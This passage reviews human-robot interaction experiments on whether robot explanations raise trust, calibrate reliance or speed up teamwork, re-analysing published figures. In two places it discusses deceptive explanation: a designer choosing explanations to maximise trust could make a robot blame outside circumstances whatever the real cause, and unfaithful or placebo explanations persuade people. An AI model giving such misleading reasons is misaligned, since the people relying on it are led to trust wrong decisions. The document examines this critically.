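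The regulation covers industrial machinery such as factory robot arms. It excludes most road vehicles, machines designed for military use, and machines built for temporary laboratory research. It also excludes many household appliances, so whether it covers a domestic robot could depend on how the law classifies that robot.

Requiring robots to give reasons as well as announcements would go further than the evidence on trust supports, because Zhu could not tell whether reasons added anything. The practical case is stronger, since the workers in LeMasurier and colleagues' scenario could solve the problem only if they knew its cause. But a manufacturer could meet a requirement to be comprehensible with a sentence that operators understand but still misinterpret, as most participants did when the robot said it could not detect a screw.

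## Whether explanations raise trust

Several of the experiments on form and timing included a silent robot for comparison, and people mostly reported more trust in the robot that explained itself. For example, the action diagram for the medicine-bottle robot increased reported trust. But none of those experiments varied the robot's reliability, so they can't show whether people trusted a reliable robot more than an unreliable one. The scout-robot experiment by Wang and colleagues did vary reliability.

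### The scout robot with a faulty camera

Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people online and analysed data from the 140 who completed the study. Each participant worked through three missions with one of six versions of the robot. Three versions were flawless, and three had the broken camera. In each group of three, one version gave only its verdict, one added how confident it was, and one added what its sensors had detected. Participants found out whether a verdict was right when they entered the building.

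| | No explanation | Confidence | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty robot** | | | |
| Trust in its ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Compliance | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| **Flawless robot** | | | |
| Trust in its ability (1–7) | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
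| Felt understanding (1–7) | 5.82 | 5.53 | 6.27 |
| Successful missions | 77.4% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct decisions | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Compliance | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |

With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly improved every measure except compliance, and neither kind was significantly better than the other. With the flawless robot, explanations made no significant difference to any measure. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who always received good advice never needed to examine the reasons for it.

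The results for the faulty robot are among the strongest evidence that explanations can help a team, but they are also puzzling. Explanations are supposed to calibrate trust, so people should trust a robot with a broken camera less than one that works. Without explanations, they trusted it about two points less. When the explanations gave confidence figures, people trusted the two robots almost equally, rating the faulty one 6.15 and the flawless one 6.18. From the questionnaire alone, one could conclude that the explanations had hidden the fault.

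### Which advice people accepted

The behavioural results suggest otherwise. Wang and colleagues don't report separately how often people accepted right and wrong recommendations, but it is possible to estimate both from the figures they published. Let e be the share of recommendations that were wrong, r the share of right recommendations that people accepted, and w the share of wrong ones they accepted. Compliance C and correct decisions D are then:

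C = (1 − e)r + ew

D = (1 − e)r + e(1 − w)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w = ½ + (C − D)/2e, and adding them gives r = (C + D − e)/2(1 − e). The robot's error rate of 16.7% would be four of the 24 buildings. For the faulty robot without explanations, C is 0.742 and D is 0.719, so w is about 0.57 and r about 0.78. The same calculation for all three versions of the faulty robot gives these estimates:

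| | No explanation | Confidence | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 57% | 28% | 34% |
| False trust rate | 13% | 6% | 7% |

If these estimates are right, people who received explanations were much better at telling good advice from bad. They accepted more of the robot's correct recommendations and about half as many of its wrong ones. Overall compliance rose by only seven to ten points because the two changes partly cancelled out.

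With confidence figures, correct decisions rose by 20 percentage points, and about 15 of those points came from people accepting right recommendations they would otherwise have rejected. Without explanations, people seem to have reacted to the robot's occasional fatal errors by doubting everything it said, including the five in six verdicts that were right. For those people, trusting most of the robot's verdicts more was an improvement.

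The estimates assume that the simulation counted unnecessary protective gear as a wrong decision. The flawless robot's results support this, since compliance and correct decisions are identical in all three of its groups. The estimates also depend on the faulty robot's error rate. A later paper on the same series of experiments gives that robot's accuracy as 80%. The pattern stays the same with an error rate of 20%. Acceptance of right advice would then be 79% without explanations, 98% with confidence figures and 93% with observations, and acceptance of wrong advice would be 56%, 32% and 36%, respectively.

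The calculation also assumes that everyone received wrong advice equally often. A death sent the team back to the beginning of the mission, so people who died may have received some of the wrong recommendations twice. Accepting 28% of four wrong recommendations means about one fatal mistake per person, yet 97% of missions in that group succeeded. A team could evidently die, start again and still succeed, so the success rate isn't a survival rate. The published averages don't allow a significance test on the estimates, and each group that received explanations from the faulty robot had only 18 or 19 people.

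### Why the faulty robot was rated so highly

Wang and colleagues think that people gave the faulty robot high ratings because its explanations made it more useful. People can work well with a robot that is sometimes wrong if they can tell from its explanations when to ignore it. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people were told before they started why a machine might make mistakes. That explanation served more as an excuse, because it didn't help anyone recognise a particular mistake.

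The questionnaire may also have missed some of what people had learned. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) lists the 13 items used to measure trust in the robot's ability. Only two concern the camera, and the rest cover the other sensors, the robot's judgement and its general competence. If the 2016 scores came from the same items, someone who gave the camera the lowest possible mark would lower their average score by only about 0.8 or 0.9 points, provided they otherwise rated the faulty robot as highly as people rated the flawless one.

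When the robots explained themselves with observations, the faulty one scored 0.5 points lower than the flawless one, compared with only 0.03 points lower when they gave confidence figures. This fits the content of the explanations, since only the observations included sensor readings, which could point to the camera. Wang and colleagues did not test the difference between the two gaps, so it may be due to chance. Publishing separate ratings for each sensor would help settle the question.

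Wang and colleagues find it concerning that people who saw only confidence figures also felt they understood the robot's decisions. They rated their understanding at 5.51 on average, close to the 5.71 of people who saw the sensor readings.

Gurney and colleagues found another reason to be careful with these ratings. The simulation was scripted, so everyone who worked with the same version of the robot received the same recommendations, and their results differed only because of their own choices. Even so, people who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent. In the three-mission experiment, each additional correct choice out of 24 was associated with a rating 0.126 points higher on the seven-point scale, after controlling for the version of the robot and how often people followed it. In a second experiment with 45 buildings, the difference was 0.100 points per choice.

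Gurney and colleagues suggest that people who feel good about their results give the robot some of the credit, and people who do badly blame it. Their data can't rule out that the more successful participants understood the robot better and liked it for that reason. Either way, a trust rating partly reflects how well the participant's session went.

This could account for some of the gain that Wang and colleagues found, because explanations led to roughly four or five more correct choices per person. At 0.126 points each, those choices would account for about half a point, while trust in the faulty robot rose by about 1.8 points. The comparison is rough because the 0.126 applies to benevolence, whereas Wang and colleagues reported ability. For ability, Gurney and colleagues had only 78 complete responses from the first experiment and found no clear relationship with correct choices. In the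 second experiment, people who made more correct choices rated the robot's ability higher, but the evidence was weaker than for benevolence.

The same problem affects *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large experiment in which a virtual agent helped people answer questions. Explainability correlated strongly with trust (p < 0.0001). But participants saw the correct answer and their running score after each question, and rated the agent only at the end. Those who had scored well might therefore have rated both the agent's explainability and their trust in it highly.

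The second scout experiment also compared three versions of a robot that learned from its mistakes. One gave only its verdict, and another added the reason. The third also described what it had learned, for example by saying that it had been wrong about the unemployment office and had adjusted its model. People followed the third version significantly more often than either of the others, and made significantly more correct decisions with it.

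### Robots that play games

Games let researchers safely test explanations with a physical robot and human partners. In *Explanations from a Robotic Partner Build Trust on the Robot's Decisions*, Javaid and Estivill-Castro (2021) had 63 people play dominoes with NAO, a small humanoid robot. They played in groups of three, with one person as the robot's partner and the other two as opponents, so only 21 people were on the robot's team.

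Five groups played three matches and received no explanations. The other 16 played two matches, and the robot explained its moves in a session between the two. It might say that it had played a double because doubles are hard to place later. In 11 of these 16 groups, the robot also went over the rules and gave playing tips. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 on the short version of Schaefer's scale.

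| | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 50.3 | 69.9 |
| Explanations of moves | 54.0 | 77.1 |
| Explanations of moves, rules and tips | 52.2 | 89.3 |

The differences between the groups were significant. But trust also rose by almost 20 points among people who received no explanations, so most of the increase among those who heard only about the robot's moves may have come from playing with it. Their final average was seven points higher than that of the people who heard nothing, a gap that an extra 33 points on each of the scale's three communication items would produce. Javaid and Estivill-Castro report that people who received explanations did rate those items very highly. The 19-point gap for the fullest explanations is too large to explain this way, since it would take an extra 90 points on each item.

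However, the paper's own figures conflict. Another table gives trust after the games separately for the robot's partner and opponents. Averaged over everyone, trust in that table was about 78 without explanations, 70 with explanations of moves, and 73 with rules and tips as well. This reverses the result, because the people who received no explanations trusted the robot most. Among the 21 people on the robot's team, the averages were 71.6, 69.5 and 76.7, but the first two each come from only five people. The paper doesn't explain why its figures conflict, so the trust scores are weak evidence for either conclusion.

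A simpler question gave clearer results. After the first match, 22 of the 33 people in the groups with the fullest explanations said that the robot's decisions made them nervous. After the explanations, five did. Among people who heard only about the moves, the number fell from eight to two of 15 without another match in between. Among those who got no explanations, it fell from 11 to nine of 15 over two further matches. People may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, but more practice with the robot can't explain the change. The change was in how people felt, though, and the groups' game results did not differ significantly.

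A questionnaire that measures moral trust separately from trust in a robot's performance is better suited to comparing robots that explain themselves with robots that don't. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) used one and found that how well a robot explained itself had a significant effect on both kinds of trust, while its predictability affected only trust in its performance. This suggests that explanations can influence what people think of a robot's character as well as its competence.

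Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022), in *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, found no effect of explanations on how competent a robot seemed. They showed 92 people short videos of two simulated robots playing Ultimate Tic-tac-toe, a harder version of tic-tac-toe with nine small boards inside a large one. Both robots used the same software to choose their moves. For about two thirds of the participants, one robot explained each move and the other only announced it. For the rest, both robots only announced their moves. After each of three videos, participants bet on which robot would win.

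Participants were no more likely to bet on the robot that explained itself, which received 90 of 183 bets. They did not rate it as significantly more competent or intelligent, but they did find it more human-like and more lively. The colour of the robots seems to have mattered at least as much as the explanations. When neither robot explained anything, people placed 57 bets on the red robot and 36 on the blue one.

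This result is not a failure of explanation, because the two robots were equally good and anyone who bet on one because it explained its moves would have been misled. A neural network chose each move, and a separate program with 12 hand-written rules then produced a justification for it, such as blocking the opponent. The explanations were therefore not faithful to how the robot chose its moves, although the reasons they gave may often have been good ones. The experiment was also a weak test of trust, since each video showed only three moves by each robot and participants did not depend on either robot for anything.

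People found the explaining robot more lively than the less talkative one, so part of any trust gained in other studies may come from the extra speech. Experimenters can check this by adding a third robot that talks just as much but gives no reasons.

### How closely people watch

One sign of trust in a working robot is how much attention people feel they must give it. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) measured this attention with 60 participants and Cozmo, a toy-sized robot on treads. The robot drove across a large map while the participant played Snake on a laptop, steering a growing line to keep it from hitting the walls or itself. The game couldn't be paused, so looking at the robot made it harder to play. Fewer key presses and more lost games indicated that the participant was watching the robot.

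The experimenter told all participants to press a button if the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on a map of space, and told half of them that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. Each participant watched three runs of about a minute. In one run, chosen at random, the robot made no mistakes, and in the other two it entered a forbidden square, either early or late.

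People who had received the explanation paid more attention to their game during the first two runs, but this effect had disappeared by the third. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that an explanation can help people get used to an unfamiliar robot, and that they then rely on what they have seen. If so, a single explanation at the start might reduce a new co-worker's needless checking in the first few minutes but make little difference after a week.

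It is uncertain whether the effect faded with experience, because every participant saw the three maps in the same order. The third run always used the map of city streets, which may have made the difference instead. Besides describing the robot, the additional sentence told people that entering a comet square was a mistake, which gave them a reason for their task and a hint that the robot would rarely do it. The robot made a mistake in two runs out of three, so it is unclear whether people were right to watch it less.

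The questionnaires showed none of this. Trust ratings did not even differ between runs with and without a mistake, although participants played more slowly around a mistake. In the scout experiment, by contrast, reported trust in the faulty robot rose with explanations, but compliance didn't change significantly.

### After a refusal

Trust is easier to lose than to build. In a navigation experiment by Robinette, a single failure by a guidance robot significantly reduced trust. Explanations may be most valuable at such moments, because people are then looking for a reason. A robot can also lose trust without making a mistake, if it declines a request and its partner cannot see the good reason for doing so.

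Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, studied this with a firefighting game. Each of the 38 participants searched a burning building with a robot teammate and put out fires, some of which needed both player and robot. Halfway through, the player called the robot to a fire, but it didn't come because it was helping someone else leave the building, out of the player's sight. Half of the players saw the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot couldn't come yet because it first had to help someone evacuate. After 30 seconds the robot was available again, and the rest of the game was identical for both groups.

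The game asked players nine times how much they trusted the robot, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | "I'm busy" | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| At the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to prevent the initial drop in trust, which was 3.9 points in one group and 3.2 in the other. But players who had received the explanation regained almost all the trust they had lost, while the others regained about half. The difference at the end of the game was significant (p = 0.026). Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to being turned down and weigh the reason later.

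Another possibility is that the explanation implied a promise, which the robot then kept. "Right now" and "first" suggest that the robot will come back, and it did. Players who had read only "I'm busy" also saw it return but had been given no reason to expect it. The two messages also differ in length and politeness, and "I'm busy" is itself a curt reason. The experiment therefore shows that a considerate explanation works better than a brusque one, but not which part of the explanation mattered.

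Players also completed a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game. Scores fell by almost the same amount in both groups, by 6.4 points out of 100 among those who read "I'm busy" and 5.8 among those who received the explanation. Webb and colleagues point out that only the first fall was significant (p = 0.047, against p = 0.090), but with 19 people in each group, one result happened to land just below the threshold and the other just above it. The questionnaire therefore provides no real evidence that the explanation protected trust overall. Ratings of the robot's integrity and of how well it acted as part of the team did rise with the explanation and fall without it. This makes sense because a refusal gives people more reason to doubt the robot's loyalty than its skill.

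Players in the game could not check the robot's explanation. It was true, but a robot that had been idling in the next room could have sent the same message. The recovery in trust also led to no measurable change in behaviour, because players needed the robot to put out some fires and had to call it even if they no longer trusted it.

A single refusal is also a mild test compared with repeated failures. According to Webb and colleagues, Esterwood and Robert had robots respond to such failures with apologies, denials, promises or explanations, and none fully restored trust in the robot's integrity. Webb and colleagues also cite Bai and Chen, who compared explanations for a robot that had departed from a person's directions. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. A designer who chose explanations only for their effect on trust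 would therefore have a reason to make the robot blame outside circumstances, whatever the real cause.

### After a mistake, in an emergency

Some of the benefit of explaining a failure may come from the robot's speech itself rather than the reasons it gives. *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022) describes two experiments with a humanoid robot that either worked properly or made mistakes. The mistakes did not significantly reduce trust when the robot made ordinary conversation, without explaining itself (p = 0.179), but they did when the researchers removed its speech (p < 0.05). These results come from separate experiments and may not differ significantly, but they are another reason to compare explanations with other kinds of speech.

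In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) made that comparison. Their participants followed a robot through a simulated office to a meeting room. The robot took a needlessly long route, including a figure of eight around some cubicles, to show that it could make mistakes. Then an emergency began and a timer counted down. A crowd ran to the left, while the robot waited at the door and pointed to an exit on the right.

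The robot showed one of four messages. Each began with a question about whether the participant would like to follow the robot, and three also included a reason. Nayyar and colleagues took the results for a group without any message from their earlier experiment in the same simulated building.

| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Request only | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
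| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

People followed the robot more often when it gave a more informative reason. "Because I am a robot" added nothing people couldn't see for themselves, and they followed the robot hardly more often than when it gave no reason. They followed it twice as often when it mentioned the closest exit as when it made the plain request (p = 0.018). After a Bonferroni correction, only the difference between the closest-exit message and no message at all is significant, and that comparison uses a group from a different experiment. A real effect is still likely, because the share of people who followed the robot rose steadily from one message to the next.

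Compliance rose, but it is doubtful that well-placed trust did too. The two exits were equally far away, so people who followed the robot because it said it knew "the closest exit" gained nothing by it. They had also just seen the robot get lost on the way to a meeting room, and the explanation gave them no way to check whether it knew the building better this time. The scout robot's explanations, by contrast, could give people reason to doubt its recommendation.

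The COVID-19 pandemic delayed Nayyar and colleagues' plan to repeat the evacuation with physical robots, and they note that people may behave differently in simulated emergencies than in real ones. In a second online experiment with 116 people, they tested whether a longer explanation would persuade more people to follow the robot. It described the emergency, how the robot knew the building's exits, and how it used its camera to find one that wasn't blocked. About 39% followed the robot after this message and 42% after the short one about the closest exit, which is not a significant difference. The long message did clearly slow people's exit, by about seven and a half seconds.

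## Whether explanations make the team faster or more successful

An explanation takes time to absorb, which slowed people's exits in the evacuation experiment, so the team finishes sooner only if the explanation saves more time than that elsewhere.

Explanations can make a team faster or more successful in two ways. They can help the person catch the robot's errors. For example, an assembler who hears that the robot is fetching long bolts "because the bracket is 40 mm thick" may know that today's bracket is thinner. Explanations can also help the person predict the robot's next action and coordinate with it, for example by clearing the spot where it is about to put a crate. Catching errors helps only if the robot makes some and the person can do something about them, but better coordination can help even if the robot makes none.

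Explanations also take time to read or hear and understand, and they distract the person from the task. An assembler who is reading a screen may misplace a screw. The effect of this distraction is easy to overlook because it appears as a mistake in the person's own work.

### When an explanation costs more time than it saves

The average time that one explanation saves is roughly

e × h × L + c − t

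Here e is the robot's error rate, h is how much the explanation raises the chance that the person catches an error, and L is the time lost to an uncaught error. c is the time saved by better coordination, and t is the time needed to take in the explanation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot hands an assembler 200 parts per shift and gives a three-second reason for each. It picks the wrong part 2% of the time, and undoing the mistake takes a minute. The explanations raise the assembler's chance of noticing a wrong part from 40% to 90%, and knowing what is coming saves a second of hesitation at each handover. The explanations therefore save an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 60 + 1 = 1.6 seconds per part but take three seconds to hear, so they slow the team by nearly five minutes per shift.

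Explanations would save time overall if the robot were wrong more than about 7% of the time, or if each error wasted more time. If each error wasted ten minutes, the benefit would rise to seven seconds. Errors set the scout robot's partner back by far more than a minute, which helps to explain why brief explanations from the faulty robot improved mission success so much.

The robot could also explain fewer handovers. Suppose it explains only the 20 in which its confidence is lowest, and these include three of the four wrong parts. With an error rate of 15%, each explanation takes three seconds and saves an average of 5.5, so the team gains 50 seconds over the shift.

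The formula leaves out the time lost to distraction, which can be just as large. If listening causes the assembler to make one extra slip per 100 handovers, and each slip takes a minute to fix, the loss is 0.6 seconds per explanation. That cancels all the time the assembler saved by catching the robot's errors in the first example.

### Teaching an assembly robot

*Transparent Interaction Based Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Bagheri, De Winter and Vanderborght, 2022) studies whether explanations help people correct a robot. A robot arm had to assemble the Cranfield benchmark, a standard test with nine parts, including two plates, four pegs and a shaft. Sixteen rules specify which parts must go on before others. The researchers withheld five of these rules, so the arm might place the separator before the square pegs and then add the top plate, after which some parts could no longer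 be fitted.

Participants had to teach the arm the rules it lacked. When it stopped with parts left over, they chose one of three instructions, only one of which was right, and the arm started again with the new rule. Finishing the assembly took three correct instructions.

While the arm worked, participants could click a button to ask why it had selected an object. In the baseline version, the arm answered only that it was programmed to select that object. In the other version, it listed its options. For example, with the base plate and square pegs in place, it could add the separator, a round peg or the shaft. This doesn't really explain why the arm chose the separator over the shaft. But the software builds the list from the rules the arm already has, so if a rule is missing, the list should include a part that can't go on yet. This makes the list more useful to a teacher than a correct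 account of the assembly that hides the missing rule.

Because of the pandemic, the experiment ran online with video clips of the arm. In the main comparison, 18 of the 21 people who saw the lists taught the arm no wrong instructions, compared with 9 of the 21 who got the baseline answer. Bagheri and colleagues don't report a significance test for this difference, but Fisher's exact test on the counts gives p = 0.009.

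The other 25 of the study's 67 participants took part in a second experiment, in which both answers appeared side by side. Seventeen of them (68%) taught no wrong instruction. Of everyone who saw the lists, 76% succeeded, compared with 43% of the baseline group, so the twofold difference in the first experiment may somewhat overstate the benefit. Bagheri and colleagues also discarded 29 of the first experiment's 71 sessions, including those of people who never asked the arm for a reason, so its results describe only people who did ask.

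Bagheri and colleagues claim a gain in efficiency in their abstract but don't report how long the runs took. Explanations could have lengthened the runs, because the video paused whenever someone asked for a reason, or shortened them by preventing wrong instructions that could send the arm into another failed assembly. On a factory floor, where each failed assembly takes minutes, the lists would probably save time overall.

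In the first experiment, people who saw the lists trusted the arm no more than the others did (p = 0.37) and were no more satisfied with its explanations (p = 0.50). People rated the lists significantly higher on trust and satisfaction only when they saw both answers together. Since both answers came from the same arm making the same moves, that result mainly shows which answer people preferred. The first experiment is more interesting because people who saw the lists did better work without trusting the arm more. They had no reason to trust it more, since it lacked five of its 16 rules.

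### Novices and experts

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested the other possible benefit, better coordination, in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. Each participant built a four-level house of 89 pieces in the video game Minecraft with a software partner the paper calls a cobot. The cobot gathered materials and crafted some of the pieces, the person did the building, and the two exchanged materials through a shared chest. The person could not give the cobot orders, and the researchers had tuned it to be highly cooperative. There was little to correct, so explanations could help mainly by showing people what the cobot was about to do.

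Each of the 30 participants built the house with the cobot three times, once with no explanation, once with a short status phrase, and once with a diagram that highlighted the active branch of the decision tree the cobot used to choose its actions. All participants could also see the game from the cobot's point of view.

The researchers had already tested the same displays on 48 people who only watched recorded games and answered questions every two minutes. Both displays helped these viewers understand the cobot's decisions, but only the decision tree helped them predict its next action. If build speed depended only on how well people could predict the cobot, the decision tree should have produced the fastest builds.

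Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues divided the builders into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built the house alone. The novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with either the tree or no explanation, and the tree gave them no benefit. The experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the cobot's guess about what they were doing than when it showed only the cobot's own decisions.

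The likely reason is that experts already knew what a sensible partner would do, so the display distracted them and gave them little new information. Novices had more to learn, but only the short phrase was quick enough to use while building. Even the novices had played the game for at least 20 hours, and a complete beginner might be too busy with the controls to read the phrase.

These results depend on two small groups that the researchers defined after noticing two clusters in the building times. The main text gives significance levels instead of minutes, so it is hard to judge how much time the experts lost. The general pattern is still plausible, and it suggests that designers may need to provide a way to turn explanations off, because an explanation that helps a worker in the first week may slow the same worker down a year later.

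Both experts and novices rated the cobot with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations, even though the display slowed the experts down. People also trusted the cobot more with the tree when the display showed only the cobot's own decisions. Workload, measured with a standard questionnaire, the NASA-TLX, is not among the ratings that differed significantly. The experts may not have noticed the slowdown.

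### Partners that people can read and edit

A decision tree explains a partner's behaviour completely, but only if the partner chooses its actions using a small tree. Such a partner may also perform worse than one whose policy is too complex to read.

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, found this drawback in Overcooked-AI, a game where two players cook and deliver soup in a shared kitchen. Fifty people each played repeatedly with one type of software partner. Some partners used decision trees that people could see and, in one version, edit between games. Others were black boxes, whose policies people could not read.

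Teams improved more over repeated games when people could edit the tree than when they could only look at it. This fits the cobot-teaching study, where people could also act on what they learned. But the black-box partners were easier to train and produced better team results, so being able to understand the tree-based partner did not make up for its weaker play.

None of the trained partners did as well as a simple set of hand-written rules for cooperating. In one kitchen, two programmed players who passed each other ingredients scored 408, compared with 306 for two who worked separately. Partners trained by an established method mostly worked alone, and people playing with them could not score much above 306. People given an accurate explanation of such a partner would learn that it was not going to cooperate, but unless they could change its policy, they could do little except plan around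 it.

### Two student experiments on simulated rescues

Two theses from Delft University of Technology found no benefit from adding particular kinds of information to a robot's explanations. In the bachelor's thesis *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024), 40 people supervised a simulated firefighting robot. The robot made some decisions itself and referred those it scored as morally sensitive to the human supervisor, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a victim. Half the participants saw local explanations, which showed how each feature of the situation contributed to the score. The other half saw global explanations, which stated a general pattern in the robot's scoring.

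The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the robot, their satisfaction with its explanations, or how often they overruled its choice of who should decide. Pandeva doesn't compare how many victims the groups saved, and the study had no group without explanations, so the thesis can't show whether either kind of explanation improved results.

The study is also a weak test of global explanations. With 20 people in each group, it could reliably detect only large differences. Some of the explanations were also poor. In one case, the robot handed over a decision because the decision was too sensitive, then added that the score exceeds the threshold in only 30.77% of such cases. Taken as a general rule, that counts against handing the decision over.

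*The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork* (Guan, 2024), a master's thesis, measured team performance in a seven-minute search-and-rescue game. A software agent kept a running estimate of how far it could trust its human partner. It lowered this estimate when the partner ignored its requests or answered late, and then asked for less help. For half of the 40 participants, the agent's messages mentioned this estimate, for example by saying it would continue searching because its trust was low. The other half received much the same messages without the reason.

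Teams averaged 15.6 points out of 36 when the robot explained its decisions and 16.2 when it didn't (p = 0.79). Scores varied so widely that the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about four. A four-point gain would be about a quarter of the average score, so the result doesn't rule out a useful effect.

Participants' comments suggest that explaining the agent's low trust can have a drawback. Nine people who received the reasons said that the agent didn't trust them enough, compared with two in the other group. The agent's trust estimate in the middle of the game was also significantly lower for people who received the reasons. The longer messages may have contributed to the lower estimate by delaying their replies, though the thesis does not establish this.

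### What people liked and what helped them

The largest comparison of methods, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 286 people answer 14 multiple-choice questions about short everyday stories. A virtual agent, pictured as a humanoid robot, suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on five. One group saw no explanations, and each of the other seven saw a different kind. Afterwards, people answered 30 questions about how clear and usable the agent's reasoning was. The table gives each group's average total for these 30 questions.

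| What people saw with the suggested answer | Rating |
|---|---|
| What would have to change for the second-likeliest answer to be right | 177 |
| Three similar cases and their answers | 172 |
| A sentence naming the most relevant feature of the story | 170 |
| A relevance score for each feature | 167 |
| The percentage of experts who chose each answer | 166 |
| A decision tree | 164 |
| Nothing | 158 |
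| A probability for each answer | 145 |

People rated the probabilities significantly lower than every other kind of explanation. Only counterfactual explanations, the first kind in the table, scored significantly higher than no explanation.

The eight groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they answered correctly, how often they took the agent's advice, or how long they needed. People who gave higher ratings answered slightly more questions correctly, and the paper concludes that explanations can improve performance. But the correlation was only 0.15, and people had seen their scores before they gave the ratings. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence, and it showed no significant benefit.

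Surprisingly, the explanations did not slow people down, even though some groups had much more to read. Some people may have skipped them. Those who did read them may have gained little, because the researchers wrote every explanation to support the agent's suggestion, even the five times the suggestion was wrong. The scout robot's confidence figures, by contrast, could cast doubt on its advice, and people who saw them made far better decisions. A list of probabilities was the least popular explanation in this study, so a designer who chose by popularity would have dropped a format that had worked well in another task.

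### Measuring speed beside a real robot

The people in these experiments watched films, played games or answered a quiz. Measuring understanding and speed in the same session is harder with a physical arm. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), 15 people used a game controller to guide a robot arm to one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. The arm's motion was meant to show which box it predicted the person wanted, without any text to read. In an earlier simulation, the researchers had paused the task halfway to ask what people understood. They didn't pause the real arm because that would have disrupted the work and raised safety risks. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues had tested understanding and speed separately for a similar reason.

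Completion time also doesn't fully measure physical work. *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) compared three ways of doing a task, two of them with a robot. People appear to have been fastest without the robot, but they rated the work as more physically demanding that way (3.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.6 with the robot). The study did not test explanations, but the same trade-off could arise with a robot that explains its decisions. For example, an explanation that adds ten seconds to a job may be worthwhile if it saves the worker from lifting a heavy part twice.

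### When the user can check the explanation

Some of the best workplace evidence comes from a task without a robot partner. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. An AI program scored each board's quality from 0 to 100. Half the workers saw only the score, and the others also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing where the program had detected possible defects.

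| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on good and defective boards. All the differences except the one in time were significant. The workers therefore made fewer errors without slowing down, although six of the 56 participants ran out of time and were excluded.

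A heatmap takes almost no extra time to read, because the worker has to look at the board anyway and now knows where to look first. More importantly, the worker can see at a glance whether the heatmap has marked a real defect, such as a missing component, or only a speck of dust, which would mean the program is wrong.

The heatmaps helped mostly by keeping workers from rejecting correct verdicts. The program alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, and workers who saw only its score would have done better by accepting every verdict. Workers with heatmaps did slightly better than the program on average. Judging from its published success rates, the program was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, so the figures for how often workers overruled its errors are based on very few images.

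Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, again without a significant change in time. The gain came from fewer false alarms, as the radiologists caught 90.4% of lesions with or without heatmaps. With heatmaps, they followed more of the program's correct predictions but overruled fewer of its wrong ones, 50.8% compared with 57.7% without them. The paper gives no significance test for the difference in overruling rates. A faint shadow on an X-ray may still be ambiguous when a heatmap highlights it, so radiologists can't check the program's predictions as easily as the factory workers can.

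Expertise seems to matter less than whether people can see the evidence directly. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy on the circuit-board task by 6.3 points for people recruited online and 7.7 points for factory workers. Experts lost time in the Minecraft study, but they were reading about decisions they could already anticipate, whereas the heatmaps showed even experienced inspectors where to look.

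A co-worker can check a robot's reason when it refers to an object they can see. If the robot says "The screw bin is empty", the co-worker can look into the bin before fetching more screws. If the robot says only that it is 93% confident, the co-worker has nothing nearby to check and has to learn over many tasks how reliable that figure is.

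## Explanations that persuade without being accurate

A co-worker who can't check a robot's reason may decide whether to accept it by how it sounds. For example, a delivery robot might tell a nurse that it isn't using the lift "because the load sensor is reading out of range". The nurse can't see the sensor, and the explanation would sound just as precise if the reading were wrong or the robot had avoided the lift for some other reason.

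### Why an inaccurate explanation can convince people

A detailed reason from a person is usually a sign of knowledge, because making one up takes effort and risks embarrassment. A language model can write a detailed reason for a wrong decision as easily as for a right one, so detail is a much poorer guide to whether a robot is right. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging each one by its content. In another study it cites, people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones.

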